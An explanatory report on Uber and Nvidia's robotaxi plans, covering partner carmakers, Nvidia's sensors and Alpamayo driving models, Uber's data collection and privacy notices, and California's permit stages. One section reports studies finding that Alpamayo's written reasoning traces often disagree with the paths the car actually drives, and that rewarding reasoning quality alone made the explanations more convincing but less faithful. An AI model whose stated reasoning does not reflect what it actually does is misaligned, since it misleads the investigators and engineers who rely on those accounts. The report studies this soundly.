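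On the same day, Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis announced a separate pilot in the Paris region. Bolt is an Estonian ride-hailing company that competes with Uber across Europe. The partners want to run Stellantis vehicles in up to five municipalities north-west of Paris from 2028, and hope to reach about 30 municipalities and move towards commercial service by 2030. They have submitted the project to a European Commission programme for self-driving transport in cities and still need approvals. Pony.ai is a "potential provider" of the software, which would run on Hyperion. Stellantis had agreed to test vehicles with Pony.ai in Europe shortly before the 2025 memorandum.

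### Does the 2025 plan still stand?

None of the four companies has announced an end to the 2025 memorandum. It always allowed each company to make other arrangements, so the later agreements formally supplement it and do not conflict with it.

Wayve now looks more likely than Nvidia to provide the software for Stellantis's robotaxis on Uber. In January 2026, Bloomberg still counted Stellantis among the companies working with Nvidia and Uber on self-driving technology. But Stellantis's June agreement with Uber would use Wayve's software, as would the French initiative that Uber has reportedly joined. Stellantis did not include the 2025 Nvidia project when it listed the existing relationships behind the June agreement, though it did not present the list as complete. DRIVE AV may still be in development for the K0 van, but the companies have published little evidence of this.

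It is also unclear whether the June agreement covers the same 5,000 vehicles with different software or additional ones, and Stellantis gave no number that would settle the question. If Wayve's software ran on Hyperion in all 5,000, Uber could still accurately call them "Nvidia-powered", but they would not count towards the 28-city plan, which requires Nvidia's own software. The plan would then lose the only carmaker for which the companies have given a number of vehicles.

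Uber has not announced a purchase contract with Stellantis, which suggests that it has not signed one. It did announce its purchase agreements for Lucid and Rivian cars, and it has more reason than Stellantis to publicise an order for 5,000 vehicles, since they would outnumber Waymo's present fleet. The companies may still have signed a contract without announcing it. Stellantis builds more than five million vehicles a year, so it may consider an order for 5,000 too small to report to investors.

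## How is Nvidia's system meant to drive the car?

Uber and Nvidia have not yet named a car for the California launch, but any car they choose will need the same equipment and software from Nvidia. Hyperion supplies the sensors and computers. An operating system called DriveOS runs the computers, and DRIVE AV drives the car within limits that separate safety software is meant to enforce. Nvidia also plans to develop the fleet with its Alpamayo models, which write out a reason for each manoeuvre.

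### Sensors and computers

According to Nvidia's specification, a Hyperion 10 car has 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, plus four cameras in the cabin and microphones on the outside. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights but work poorly in the dark. Radar works in darkness and fog and measures the speed of objects, but gives only a coarse picture of them. Lidar measures distances precisely with laser pulses. Ultrasonic sensors detect things within a few metres, such as a kerb.

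Nvidia's system runs on two DRIVE AGX Thor chips on a single board. Each can perform up to 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, or 2,000 trillion on less precise 4-bit numbers. Developers can therefore speed up a driving model by rounding its numbers, as long as it still drives well.

In Fierce Sensors' *Sensors are key to Nvidia tie-up with Uber for 100k robotaxis*, Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive platform, explained that if a sensor fails, a redundant system takes over so that the car can stop safely. The second computer serves the same purpose. The power supply needs a backup too, because a single electrical fault could otherwise shut down both computers. Nvidia's specification doesn't cover the vehicle's power supply, steering or brakes, so duplicating those is probably the carmaker's job. The car has only one lidar, so the cameras and radars have to compensate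 if it fails.

### Operating system, safety software and driving software

DriveOS manages the computers' memory and processing time. It is certified to ASIL D, the strictest level in the car industry's standard for electronic faults. The certificate covers the operating system's own reliability and does not show that a driving model running on it will choose the right manoeuvre.

Halos is Nvidia's name for its whole safety system, from tests in the data centre to software in the car. In March 2026, Nvidia described the in-car part, Halos OS, as having three layers: DriveOS at the bottom, safety middleware that connects the programs above it, and safety applications at the top. One of these applications is an "active safety stack", a term that usually covers functions such as automatic emergency braking.

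Nvidia says this stack provides "guardrails" for AI systems that reason. Engineers write the rules of conventional safety software and can test them one at a time, but a learned model's behaviour comes from its training, and nobody can list in advance what it will do in every street. If the model planned to continue at 30 miles per hour towards a stopped lorry, conventional software could measure the distance independently, calculate how much room the car needs to stop, and brake if the plan left too little.

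Such software helps only with the dangers its rules cover. It might prevent a collision with the lorry but fail to respond correctly to a police officer directing traffic against the lights. If the rules are too cautious, the car will brake hard for a plastic bag and risk being hit from behind. Nvidia's March release does not explain what happens when the safety software and the learned model conflict. It also does not give the number of times the safety software intervened in tests, which would help show how much passengers will depend on it.

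DRIVE AV is the complete driving software, but its relationship to Alpamayo is unclear. Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a reference page updated in August 2026, lists "Alpamayo is NVIDIA's self-driving stack" as a common error, because Alpamayo is a family of models and development tools. By December, however, Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* was offering Hyperion with an "Alpamayo Stack". Nvidia may be renaming its driving software, but that page doesn't explain the term.

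### From camera images to a path

Nvidia introduced the first Alpamayo model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and later renamed it Alpamayo 1. In one of the paper's examples, a car following a red car along a wet road comes to roadworks, where cones and barriers obstruct the way.

Alpamayo receives four video frames from each of four cameras, covering the last 0.4 seconds, along with a record of the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It divides each frame into small patches and converts them into tokens, the units a language model processes. A frame of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The model's published inputs do not include radar or lidar, so if the car uses them, another part of the software must process their data.

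A language model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) then writes the reasoning trace, which Nvidia calls a "chain of causation". In the training examples, each trace links a driving decision to its visible causes. The decisions come from a fixed list that includes yielding, changing lanes and "nudging", a small sideways move around an obstacle. At the roadworks, the model wrote that the car was nudging to the right to avoid the barriers.

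A second network, the "action expert", has two billion parameters and produces the car's path. It starts with random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of values, by default in ten steps. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for a tenth of a second, so the path covers the next 6.4 seconds.

Simple equations convert these values into positions. If the car has speed *v*, acceleration *a* and path curvature *κ*, then a tenth of a second later:

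- its speed is *v* + 0.1*a*
- its heading has changed by 0.1*κv* + 0.005*κa* radians

If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared and following a curvature of 0.01 per metre, then in a tenth of a second it slows to 9.9 metres per second, travels about a metre and turns by just over half a degree. To pass the barriers, the path would curve right, then left to straighten up. This method prevents the model from producing a path in which the car jumps sideways. The car then follows the beginning of the path while the model processes new images and plans again.

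Alpamayo 1.5, which Nvidia released in March 2026, also accepts navigation guidance, such as an instruction to turn at the next junction. Developers can replay a difficult scene, question the model about its decision and add a constraint in plain language. The new version also works with different numbers and arrangements of cameras, which matters because the planned fleet includes several makes of car.

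### Training and the first tests

Nvidia trained and tested Alpamayo-R1 on 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. Uber's data is meant to reach later models through a joint "data factory" that collects and sorts it. For Alpamayo-R1, the researchers also prepared 700,000 video segments with reasoning traces, which are written explanations of the driving decisions. People wrote some of the traces, but most came from AI models such as GPT-5, which were given the video and a record of what the car did next. To limit hindsight, the traces could include only causes that were visible in the two seconds before the decision. Even so, the driver may have acted for a different reason, since the traces were written afterwards by other people or by AI models.

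Training had three stages. The model first learned to predict paths, then to imitate reasoning traces and paths together. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers and received a score for each. The score depended on the quality of the reasoning, whether the trace and path agreed, and the path itself, including its smoothness and any collisions.

In the first kind of test, researchers compared the model's paths with those human drivers had taken in recordings. The model made six attempts at each scene, and the researchers measured the average distance between the closest attempt and the human's path over about six seconds. On difficult scenes, the average error was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for a baseline trained on the same clips without traces. A third version, which learned to name its manoeuvres without giving reasons, had an error of 0.928 metres,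 so about half the improvement came with naming the manoeuvre alone. These models had 0.5 billion parameters, a twentieth as many as the version Nvidia released.

In the second test, the model controlled a simulated car in 75 difficult 20-second scenarios. The car left the drivable area in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the baseline, a difference of about five scenarios. It had a close encounter with another road user in 3%, compared with 4% for the baseline, a difference well within the margins of error. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test couldn't show how they would have reacted to it.

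Nvidia's summary of the paper reports a 35% reduction in close encounters as the main result. In the paper's first version, 35% was the reduction in leaving the drivable area, and close encounters fell by only 25%. *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives close-encounter rates of 11% and 17%, which are consistent with a 35% reduction, so Nvidia may have revised its results later.

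A separate comparison of reward schemes suggests that most of the safety gain came from rewarding safe paths, not from better reasoning. When Nvidia rewarded good reasoning and agreement between the reasoning trace and the path, the rate of close encounters fell from 6.9% to 6.2%. Adding a reward for safe paths reduced it to 3.7%.

Nvidia also ran the model in a test car on city streets. The car handled what the paper describes as complex urban scenarios without human intervention, but the paper gives no mileage, number of trips or comparison with another system. The test shows that the model could control a real car, but not how often it would fail. The model took 99 milliseconds to produce a path, including 70 to write the trace. Nvidia measured this on an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation graphics processor, not on Thor.

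### Later versions

Alpamayo 2 Super, the latest version in Nvidia's August 2026 reference page, has over three times as many parameters as its predecessors and can use cameras all around the car. Nvidia gives these figures for the three generations:

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Driving video used in training | 80,000 hours | 80,000 hours | About 115,000 hours |
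| Average path error on difficult recordings | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Simulation score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The large improvement came with version 1.5, the first one released with reinforcement learning. The much bigger Alpamayo 2 Super reduced the path error by only half a centimetre, and its simulation score's margin of error overlaps with that of version 1.5. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper defines the simulation score as the average number of kilometres between incidents (close encounters or departures from the drivable area). If Nvidia still uses that definition, the best model has an incident about every 1.5 kilometres. The scenes are deliberately hard, so this figure doesn't predict performance on ordinary streets, but a driverless service has to handle hard scenes too.

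Alpamayo 2 Super also scored lower than OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's own test of reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes (0.433 versus 0.502).

In June 2026, Nvidia (2026) introduced AlpaGym, which trains models in simulation on the consequences of their decisions. The other road users in AlpaGym can react to the car, unlike those in the 2025 tests.

### Does the written reasoning explain the path?

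Nvidia says on its robotaxi page that the trace makes each decision "transparent and auditable". An audit requires the trace to show what determined the car's path. If it merely sounds plausible, it could mislead investigators after a crash.

The model's design gives reason to doubt that the trace fully explains how the car drives. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert reads the language model's whole internal record, including the images, and not just the trace. The action expert can therefore steer around barriers that the trace never mentions, or ignore barriers that the trace describes correctly.

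Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images the same, changed the meaning of the trace, for example from nudging left to nudging right, and measured how far the path moved. To exclude the effect of rewording alone, they subtracted the change that a paraphrase caused. In four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, the path moved much less than when they blanked out the cameras. They concluded that the written reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving it is supposed to explain.

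Traces and paths also fail to match when nobody has edited them. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, compared the two in rare situations such as roadworks, accidents and bad weather. In their illustration, the trace correctly describes the right side of the lane as closed and includes slowing down and steering slightly left, but the path continues straight ahead at the same speed. Alpamayo 2's path matched every action in its trace in 14% of scenarios, and Alpamayo 1.5's did in 16%. This measure is strict because one mismatch counts as a failure. On average, 56% of the actions in Alpamayo 2's traces matched its path, and 61% in Alpamayo 1.5's.

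When the trace and the path disagreed, the trace was usually right. Wagner and colleagues converted the written actions into paths, which were typically better than the models' original ones. The models had thus often described the right response without acting on it, which suggests that developers could improve the driving by connecting the trace and the path more closely.

The evidence is less clear on whether the written reasoning already makes the driving safer. Alpamayo 2 planned better in these rare situations than any other model in the study, with an average error of 2.5 metres, compared with 10 metres for the best model that doesn't reason in words. But AutoVLA, which also reasons in words, had an error of 22 metres, so Alpamayo's lead may owe more to its size and training data. Without the reasoning, some models planned worse and others better. One explanation that fits these results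 and Nvidia's is that a model improves by learning to write out its reasoning during training, but gains little from writing it while driving.

Some evidence suggests a closer connection between the reasoning trace and the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The path shifted 5.3 times as much when the trace changed as when it stayed the same. The trace may have influenced the path, but the disturbance could also have changed both. Either way, the trace could still serve as an alarm, and *Drive the Thoughts* proposes software that looks for contradictions between trace and path while the car is driving.

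Nvidia recognised the problem in its 2025 paper. In one example, the trace correctly had the car stop at a junction and then move off, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. Nvidia addressed this by rewarding agreement between trace and path, which raised its consistency score from 0.62 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the score fell to 0.53, so the explanations became more convincing but matched the driving less well.

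Even with the remedy, a trace and a path can agree without one causing the other. Nvidia also used its own data and simpler matching rules, which may be why its score is so much higher than those in the later study. In August 2026, Nvidia made the narrower argument that the traces help developers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. That is plausible even if the connection between trace and path is weak. If the trace mentions the barriers but the path runs into them, engineers know to examine the action expert. But the experiments give little support for treating a trace as a reliable account of why a car did something.

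### Which model runs in the car?

The published Alpamayo models run in data centres and are meant mainly to train smaller models for the car. Nvidia calls the large model a "teacher" and the smaller one a "student". In this process, called distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs or internal representations. Developers then round the student's numerical values so that it runs quickly enough on Thor. In the 2025 road test, however, Alpamayo-R1 itself drove the research car.

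In its published form, Alpamayo 2 Super is too large to run in the car. Nvidia measured peak memory use of about 76 gigabytes with seven cameras, and the car's Thor computer has 64. Once the car is on the road, developers can still use the teacher to label new video or compare the student's decisions with its own.

The Alpamayo test results therefore measure the teachers, and the student that drives Uber's passengers could do better or worse. The student will be smaller, which usually makes a model less capable, but Nvidia can train it specifically for the fleet's sensors and for each city. Nvidia has not said whether the student will write traces as it drives. If it doesn't, the teacher could write one later from the recorded video, but that would be one model's explanation of another's driving.

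Nvidia expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. An early 2027 arrival would coincide with the start of the launch window for Los Angeles and San Francisco.

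## Which Uber data trains Nvidia's models?

A model that drives robotaxis needs training data from the kind of driving robotaxis do, such as picking up a passenger outside a busy airport terminal. In October 2025, Uber said it would collect more than 3 million hours of "robotaxi-specific" data for a joint data factory, a system for sorting, labelling and simulating recordings. By December 2026, the companies had not published a list of the data Nvidia had received or said which Nvidia models had been trained on it.

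News reports often shorten all this to "Uber rides", as in SlashGear's *Nvidia Wants To Use Your Uber Rides To Train The Next Generation*. *Uber Creates ‘AV Labs’ To Leverage Data For Future Robotaxi Routes* (Estrada, 2026) described Uber's new data division as managing data from Uber trips. Uber itself advertises "data from billions of trips" when recruiting engineers for the division. For nearly all of those trips, though, Uber probably has no recording of the road, only data collected by the app and the phones, which a model can't use to learn to steer.

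### Trip records, dashcam video and sensor recordings

| Data | What it can teach | What it lacks | Evidence that Nvidia gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip records (times, routes, pick-up and drop-off points) | Where people want to go, where cars stop, which streets are slow | Any view of the road | In January 2025 the companies called trips a source of data, without listing what Uber would hand over |
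| Dashcam video | What streets look like and how other road users behave | Usually side and rear views, and measured distances | Uber offers it to self-driving partners but does not name Nvidia |
| Synchronised camera, lidar and radar recordings | How to detect objects, judge distances and imitate a human driver's path | What would have happened if the driver had acted differently | The 3 million hours announced in October 2025 probably consist largely of these |

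Trip records cover driving behaviour as well as routes. In its privacy notice for drivers, Uber (2026) lists harsh braking, harsh turning and speeding among the data it collects from their phones. If many drivers brake hard at the same junction, engineers have a good reason to send a camera car there, because the phone data can't show whether the drivers were braking for cyclists, a pothole or a badly placed traffic light. Trip records are also useful for parts of a robotaxi service other than driving. In *Driving autonomous forward*, Uber offers partners mapping data to improve pick-ups, routes and arrival times.

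A dashcam usually faces forwards, so a model trained only on its video would not learn to check the next lane before moving over. Cosmos, Nvidia's collection of video models and tools, can partly make up for this. Nvidia trained Cosmos further on 20,000 hours of real driving so that it could turn a single camera's video into matching views from several cameras. The company reports that the generated video improved model performance in conditions such as fog and rain. But the added views are plausible guesses, so if a cyclist was riding beside the car, outside the dashcam's view, Cosmos may generate an empty lane.

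Specially equipped cars record real driving with cameras and lidar. Their sensors share a clock, so a developer can match a shape in a camera image with the distance the lidar measured at the same instant. The driver's steering and braking also give the model a path to imitate. But the recordings cover only what the driver did, and a careful driver provides few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Developers use simulation to supply the missing examples.

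### What Uber agreed to provide

Uber and Nvidia made their first agreement in January 2025. In a joint release, they wrote that they would "look to pair" data from Uber's millions of daily trips with Cosmos and DGX Cloud, which lets developers use Nvidia's training computers. The aim was to help Uber's self-driving partners build better models, which suggests that the data would mainly benefit developers other than Uber and Nvidia.

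Nvidia called Uber's contribution "rich driving datasets", which sounds more like video than trip records. Bloomberg later described the agreement as a way to improve Nvidia's own AI models and the chip technology it sells to carmakers. These descriptions can all be true, because Cosmos is both an Nvidia model and a tool for other developers. But trip records alone would be of little use to a system that searches and generates video. Either Uber had some video to offer in January 2025, or the companies announced the agreement before deciding what it would cover. They promised more details later that year.

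In October, PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Uber Join Forces to Accelerate Autonomous Driving* reported, citing a post on X, that Cosmos would train on Uber's recordings of airport pick-ups, complex junctions and changing weather. The aims were more precise simulation, faster rounds of further training and more reliable behaviour in difficult conditions. This is the clearest description of an Nvidia model that would learn from Uber's data, but it is second-hand and describes a plan.

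The announcement on 28 October added 3 million hours of "robotaxi-specific" data. Uber would collect the data, and Nvidia would supply the processors and Cosmos tools to work on it. The companies did not define "robotaxi-specific", but it presumably covers the stopping, waiting and kerbside manoeuvres that are much more common in taxi driving than in commuting.

A single car would have to record day and night for 342 years to collect three million hours of driving. The total is about 26 times the driving video that Nvidia used to train Alpamayo 2 Super. At the time of the October announcement, Nvidia was also releasing what it called its largest multi-sensor dataset, which The Robot Report said contained 1,700 hours of camera, radar and lidar recordings from 25 countries.

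In a 2026 overview of its robotaxi customers, Nvidia wrote that it and Uber "are also building" the data factory to pick out rare scenarios from the fleet's driving data.

### AV Labs and its cars

In January 2026 Uber set up AV Labs, a division that gathers driving data for self-driving companies, according to *Uber launches AV Labs to collect long-tail autonomous vehicle data* (Awan, 2026). "Long-tail" events are individually rare but so varied that a car will keep meeting new ones, such as a mattress in the road. Min Cai, who leads the data collection, earlier worked on AI infrastructure for Uber's former self-driving division.

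Uber's launch statement describes the role of trips more precisely than the recruitment page does. In *Accelerating the world's autonomous future*, Guo (2026) wrote that the trips create the "operational coverage and real-world context needed to capture" high-quality driving data. In other words, Uber's network takes cars to places where unusual things happen, but someone still has to fit them with sensors.

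AV Labs began with one car, a Hyundai Ioniq 5. In June 2026 Uber announced that it would deploy 500 of these electric cars around the world that year, to record 2 million miles a month for more than 30 partners. It would start with 50, according to bulletin.co.za's *Uber expands its autonomous vehicle data collection network*. The article also calls the cars autonomous vehicles, but humans will drive them. techyes' *Uber av lab self driving data collection* (2026) adds that the drivers take ordinary paying passengers, so the cars should record plenty of real pick-ups and drop-offs.

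Each car has 14 cameras, eight lidars and nine radars, according to da Costa in *Uber’s Fleet Of 500 Data-Collection Vehicles To Hit the Road This Year*. Hyperion 10 has the same number of cameras and radars but only one lidar. The extra lidars probably make labelling more accurate by helping developers measure what the cameras saw. The similar equipment should also make the recordings easier to use for Hyperion cars, though the position of each sensor matters as much as the number of sensors.

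S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors* reports that Roush, an engineering company, fits the equipment and that Nvidia's Drive Thor computer processes the data. Nvidia is therefore a supplier to the programme even if it never receives the recordings. The article names Avride, Waymo and WeRide among the partners the fleet will support. Nvidia may be another, but neither Uber nor Nvidia has confirmed this.

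Reports have also mentioned Lucid Air cars in the collection fleet and a plan to put sensors on drivers' own vehicles. Uber hasn't confirmed either in its published descriptions of the work. Its executives said at the start that they weren't committed to the Ioniq 5, so another model is possible, but Uber's robotaxi plans use the Lucid Gravity, not the Air. In its notice about filming on public roads, Uber says that third-party operators own and drive the camera cars, which could mean a contractor with a fleet or a driver with one car. Uber also mentions "dashcam networks" as a source of footage, so it may already receive video from some drivers' cars, but a dashcam is far simpler than a set of 31 synchronised sensors.

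### How long would 3 million hours take?

Uber gave the Nvidia target in hours and the Ioniq 5 fleet's output in miles, so comparing them requires an assumption about speed. Two million miles a month from 500 cars is 4,000 miles per car. At an average of 20 mph, including stops, each car would drive for 200 hours a month, or about 46 hours a week, roughly a full-time job for one driver. The fleet would record 100,000 hours a month and need 30 months to reach 3 million hours.

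The time needed to reach 3 million hours depends heavily on the fleet's speed. At 15 mph, the fleet would spend more hours covering the same distance, so it would reach the total in 22.5 months. At 25 mph, it would take 37.5 months. Uber plans to expand the fleet in 2027, which would shorten these times.

This only illustrates the scale, because the Ioniq 5 cars are not known to count towards the 3 million hours. Uber announced the cars eight months later, for many partners, and did not connect the two figures. It has not connected the target with its existing recordings either. Uber says its collection fleets and dashcams have captured over 100,000 hours in the United States and Europe, which would be about a thirtieth of the target if they all counted.

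A developer may need much less data for its first launch. According to techyes, Uber executive Balaji Krishnamurthy suggested that a self-driving company needs at least 10 million miles of data before its first public driverless service. The Ioniq 5 fleet could record that distance in five months at its planned rate, which would take 500,000 hours of driving at 20 mph. But the figure is only Krishnamurthy's theory, and 10 million miles on empty motorways would be less useful than a fraction of that distance in city centres.

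These sensors are unlikely to record any particular Uber ride. Krishnamurthy put Uber's trips, which include deliveries, at 40 million a day, or about 1.2 billion a month. If the average recorded trip were five miles long and the cars never drove empty, 2 million miles would cover 400,000 trips, or one in 3,000.

### One event in the data factory

Suppose a collection car is leaving an airport terminal in the rain. A man pulling a suitcase steps out between two parked vans, and the driver brakes. The event lasts about ten seconds. Nvidia has described most of the steps that turn a recording of such an event into training data, but it hasn't published the details of its system with Uber.

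**Ingestion.** The car stores its sensor recordings with the time and location. At the data centre, software typically checks the files for damage, aligns the sensors' timestamps and cuts the recordings into short clips.

**Search.** Most clips show nothing new, so training on all of them would waste computing power. Motional, another self-driving developer, selected 20,000 clips totaling 105 hours from 10,000 hours of human driving, or about 1%. The same proportion of 3 million hours would be 31,500 hours. Cosmos has tools for searching video, and in January 2025 Nvidia said that Waabi would use them to find and select video and that Wayve was evaluating them for finding unusual scenes. An engineer might search for a pedestrian coming out between parked vehicles and find the man with the suitcase, even though nobody had tagged the clip. However, engineers may not think to search for a danger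 they have never imagined.

**Labelling.** Software marks the man, the vans and the kerb in each frame and uses the lidar to add their distances. A driving model that reasons in words also needs a label that gives the reason for the braking. In *Model Development for Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles*, Nvidia offers Alpamayo for producing such labels on a large scale. Here the label might be "brake because a pedestrian is entering the lane". If the driver had braked because the passenger shouted, the outward-facing video would not show that the label was wrong. Motional used both people and models to verify its clips, which had about 12 reasoning labels each.

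**Synthetic variants.** Software next rebuilds the scene in three dimensions plus time ("4D") so that developers can change it. Four kinds of weather, three times of day and five moments for the man to step out would give them 60 versions. Nvidia says developers can turn thousands of human-driven miles into billions of virtual ones this way. They can test how the model responds when the man appears half a second later without endangering a pedestrian. But all 60 versions contain only one real observation of how a person with a suitcase moves, and if the simulated man walks unnaturally, the model may learn to predict unnatural movement.

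Nvidia could train two kinds of model on the clip. Cosmos would learn how scenes develop and then generate more realistic airport scenes for every developer who uses it. A driving model such as Alpamayo would learn what to do when the man appears. The October report was about Cosmos. Nvidia's published training totals for Alpamayo do not show how much of the video, if any, came from Uber.

**Testing.** In closed-loop testing, the model drives through the simulated scene and its actions change what happens next. If it brakes late, the car gets closer to the man. For a fair test, engineers need to keep every version of this event out of the training data. Otherwise a model trained on the rainy version might pass the dry one from memory. If the model fails, engineers can search the fleet's recordings for similar events and retrain it. Nvidia calls this cycle a "flywheel" because each round is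 supposed to make the next one more productive.

### Faces, number plates and consent

Uber states in *Responsibly collecting roadway data* that "we do not blur faces in the training data". Da Costa wrote that Uber blurs faces and number plates, but Uber's own notice is better evidence about faces. Uber argues that a pedestrian's eye contact or quick turn of the head helps a model predict whether that person will cross. This is plausible, but Uber gives no measurement of how much worse a model does with blurred faces. The notice does not address the blurring of number plates, but it allows people to request the removal of recordings of their plates, which suggests that some are legible.

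Uber does not ask passers-by for consent. In the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, it relies on its own and its partners' "legitimate interest" in developing self-driving technology. Data protection law there allows companies to use personal data on this basis unless people's rights outweigh the interest. Depending on where they live, people may be entitled to see or delete recordings of themselves. They have to tell Uber as much as they can about the date, time and place, so the right is of little use to anyone who didn't notice the car. Deleting a clip also doesn't undo what a model has learned from it, and Uber's notice does not address this.

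Uber says its contracts forbid partners from identifying or profiling anyone in the video. It also encrypts the data and limits its employees' access. These protections depend on the companies following them, because the faces remain in the recordings. Uber will process requests from law enforcement under its usual guidelines.

Separate privacy notices cover the people who use Uber's app. The notice for riders allows Uber to use trip and location data for research and development, including training machine-learning models. Uber again relies on legitimate interests instead of consent. The notice lists research partners and suppliers of AI tools among the companies that may receive riders' data, but it has no category for developers of self-driving cars. Nvidia could count as a supplier of AI tools if it processed the data on Uber's behalf, but less easily if it used the data to train its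 own products.

Uber's terms for drivers are more relevant to video, because they include dashcam footage in "user content", which Uber may use for research. The machine-learning models Uber gives as examples are for matching, routing and identity checks, not self-driving. It is unclear whether a robotaxi model would count as one that enables Uber's services. Uber may keep data for seven years where research requires it. The privacy settings it lists for riders and drivers include no separate choice about self-driving research, although people in some places can object to the use of their data. Drivers have a particular reason to want that choice, because their footage could help build a service that competes with them for fares.

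Two notices apply to a passenger in one of the Ioniq 5 cars. The rider notice covers the booking and the phone's location. The notice about filming on public roads covers the outward-facing cameras, which may record the passenger walking up to the car.

### Who controls the data, and do rivals get it too?

Uber is the "controller" of personal data in the road recordings, which means under data protection law that it decides why and how to use the data. In Europe it shares this role with its Dutch subsidiary. Being the controller does not make Uber the owner of the recordings, and Uber and Nvidia have not published the contract terms that would settle ownership. They also haven't said who owns the labels, the synthetic variants or a model trained on them. A trained model could be the most valuable of these, because Nvidia could keep using it after deleting the original video, unless its contract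 with Uber forbids that.

Partners may use the recordings only for their own research and development on self-driving vehicles. It is unclear how this limit would apply to Cosmos, which Nvidia also offers for robots. Nvidia releases Cosmos models under an open licence, so if one is trained on Uber's video, developers without an Uber agreement could benefit too.

Nvidia's competitors can get data from AV Labs directly. According to techyes, Uber will give the driving data for free to any of its partners, which include Wayve, Nuro and Waabi. Da Costa writes about Uber selling infrastructure to developers, but that seems to describe its wider business, which includes mapping, insurance and fleet services. Free data fits Uber's strategy of working with many developers. Uber and Nvidia haven't said whether Uber may offer the 3 million hours to companies other than Nvidia.

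Waymo's inclusion among the partners is more surprising, since it plans to leave Uber's app and may need the data less than most. Its fleet is about eight times the size of the planned Ioniq 5 fleet, and every car has sensors that can record its driving, including mistakes a human driver would not make. Uber's recordings would be most useful to Waymo in cities where it does not yet operate. They could be useful everywhere to a developer without its own robotaxi fleet, such as Nvidia.

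## What must happen in each city before the cars run driverless?

Uber and Nvidia said in a joint release in March 2026 that they plan to take each city through three stages. Cars first collect data, then an "operator-led" service opens, and finally the cars run without a driver. In the release, the companies gave no length, mileage or safety threshold for any stage and did not define "operator-led".

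State law fills some of these gaps for the two launch cities, which are both in California. A robotaxi service there needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. The table matches their permits to the stages, under DMV rules adopted on 28 April 2026. The matching is an inference, because the companies have not said which permits they will seek.

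| Stage | Who drives | Who can ride | DMV permit | CPUC self-driving permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | A human | Staff, and possibly ordinary Uber passengers | None if the car only records | None |
| Operator-led launch, free | Software, with a test driver at the wheel | The public | Testing with a driver | Drivered pilot |
| Operator-led launch, paid | Software, with a driver at the wheel | The public | Deployment | Drivered deployment |
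| Driverless testing | Software | Staff, or the public for free | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot, if the public rides |
| Driverless service | Software | The public, for a fare | Deployment | Driverless deployment |

### Stage one: data collection

The companies said that data-collection vehicles would help train Alpamayo on "city-specific driving nuances". Humans will almost certainly drive these vehicles, as they do the AV Labs cars that Uber runs for many partners, though the companies did not say so. Nvidia could also run its own software in "shadow mode", where the software plans a path without controlling the car, and compare that path with the human driver's. This would be an inexpensive way to find where the model would drive differently from local drivers, but neither company has said it will do this.

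A car that only records needs no self-driving permit in California, because the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* restricts "autonomous mode", in which the system drives. It is less clear whether a car needs a permit if the full driving system is installed but switched off, because the rules on test drivers also cover "conventional mode", in which the human drives. Uber can charge for an ordinary trip in a car that carries sensors, but the DMV forbids companies to charge the public for rides in a self-driving test vehicle.

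The companies do not make clear which cars will collect the data. Their release describes "the fleet" as moving from data collection to the operator-led launch, which suggests that the Hyperion cars will collect data and later drive themselves. But the wording may be loose, and the AV Labs cars could do the recording instead. Still, collecting data first seems to be Nvidia's normal practice. The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Nvidia's software for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe, and *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reports that this programme will also start with data collection, in Madrid in 2027.

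The companies have not said what would end the first stage. A sensible test would be to keep some local recordings out of training and test the model's planning on them. If it does well, and new recordings no longer contain situations it handles badly, more human driving will improve it little. Before a company tests on public roads in California, it must also test the cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended driving conditions as closely as practicable, and reasonably conclude that the cars are safe to operate in those conditions.

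### Why would a general model need local data?

Nvidia trained Alpamayo-R1 on driving from more than 1,700 cities to help it cope with streets it has never seen. But some differences between cities don't show up in a camera image. In California, a driver may usually turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City that is illegal unless a sign allows it, so a car must behave differently in two scenes that look nearly identical. At some junctions in Melbourne, drivers turn right from the far left lane and wait for the cross street's light to change. In Germany, a driver at a junction without signs gives way to traffic from the right.

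Engineers can give a model a city's traffic rules directly, but recordings of driving there also show how people apply them. Drivers may merge into a three-second gap in one city but wait for a five-second gap in another. A robotaxi that waits for the longer gap in the first city will hold up the cars behind it.

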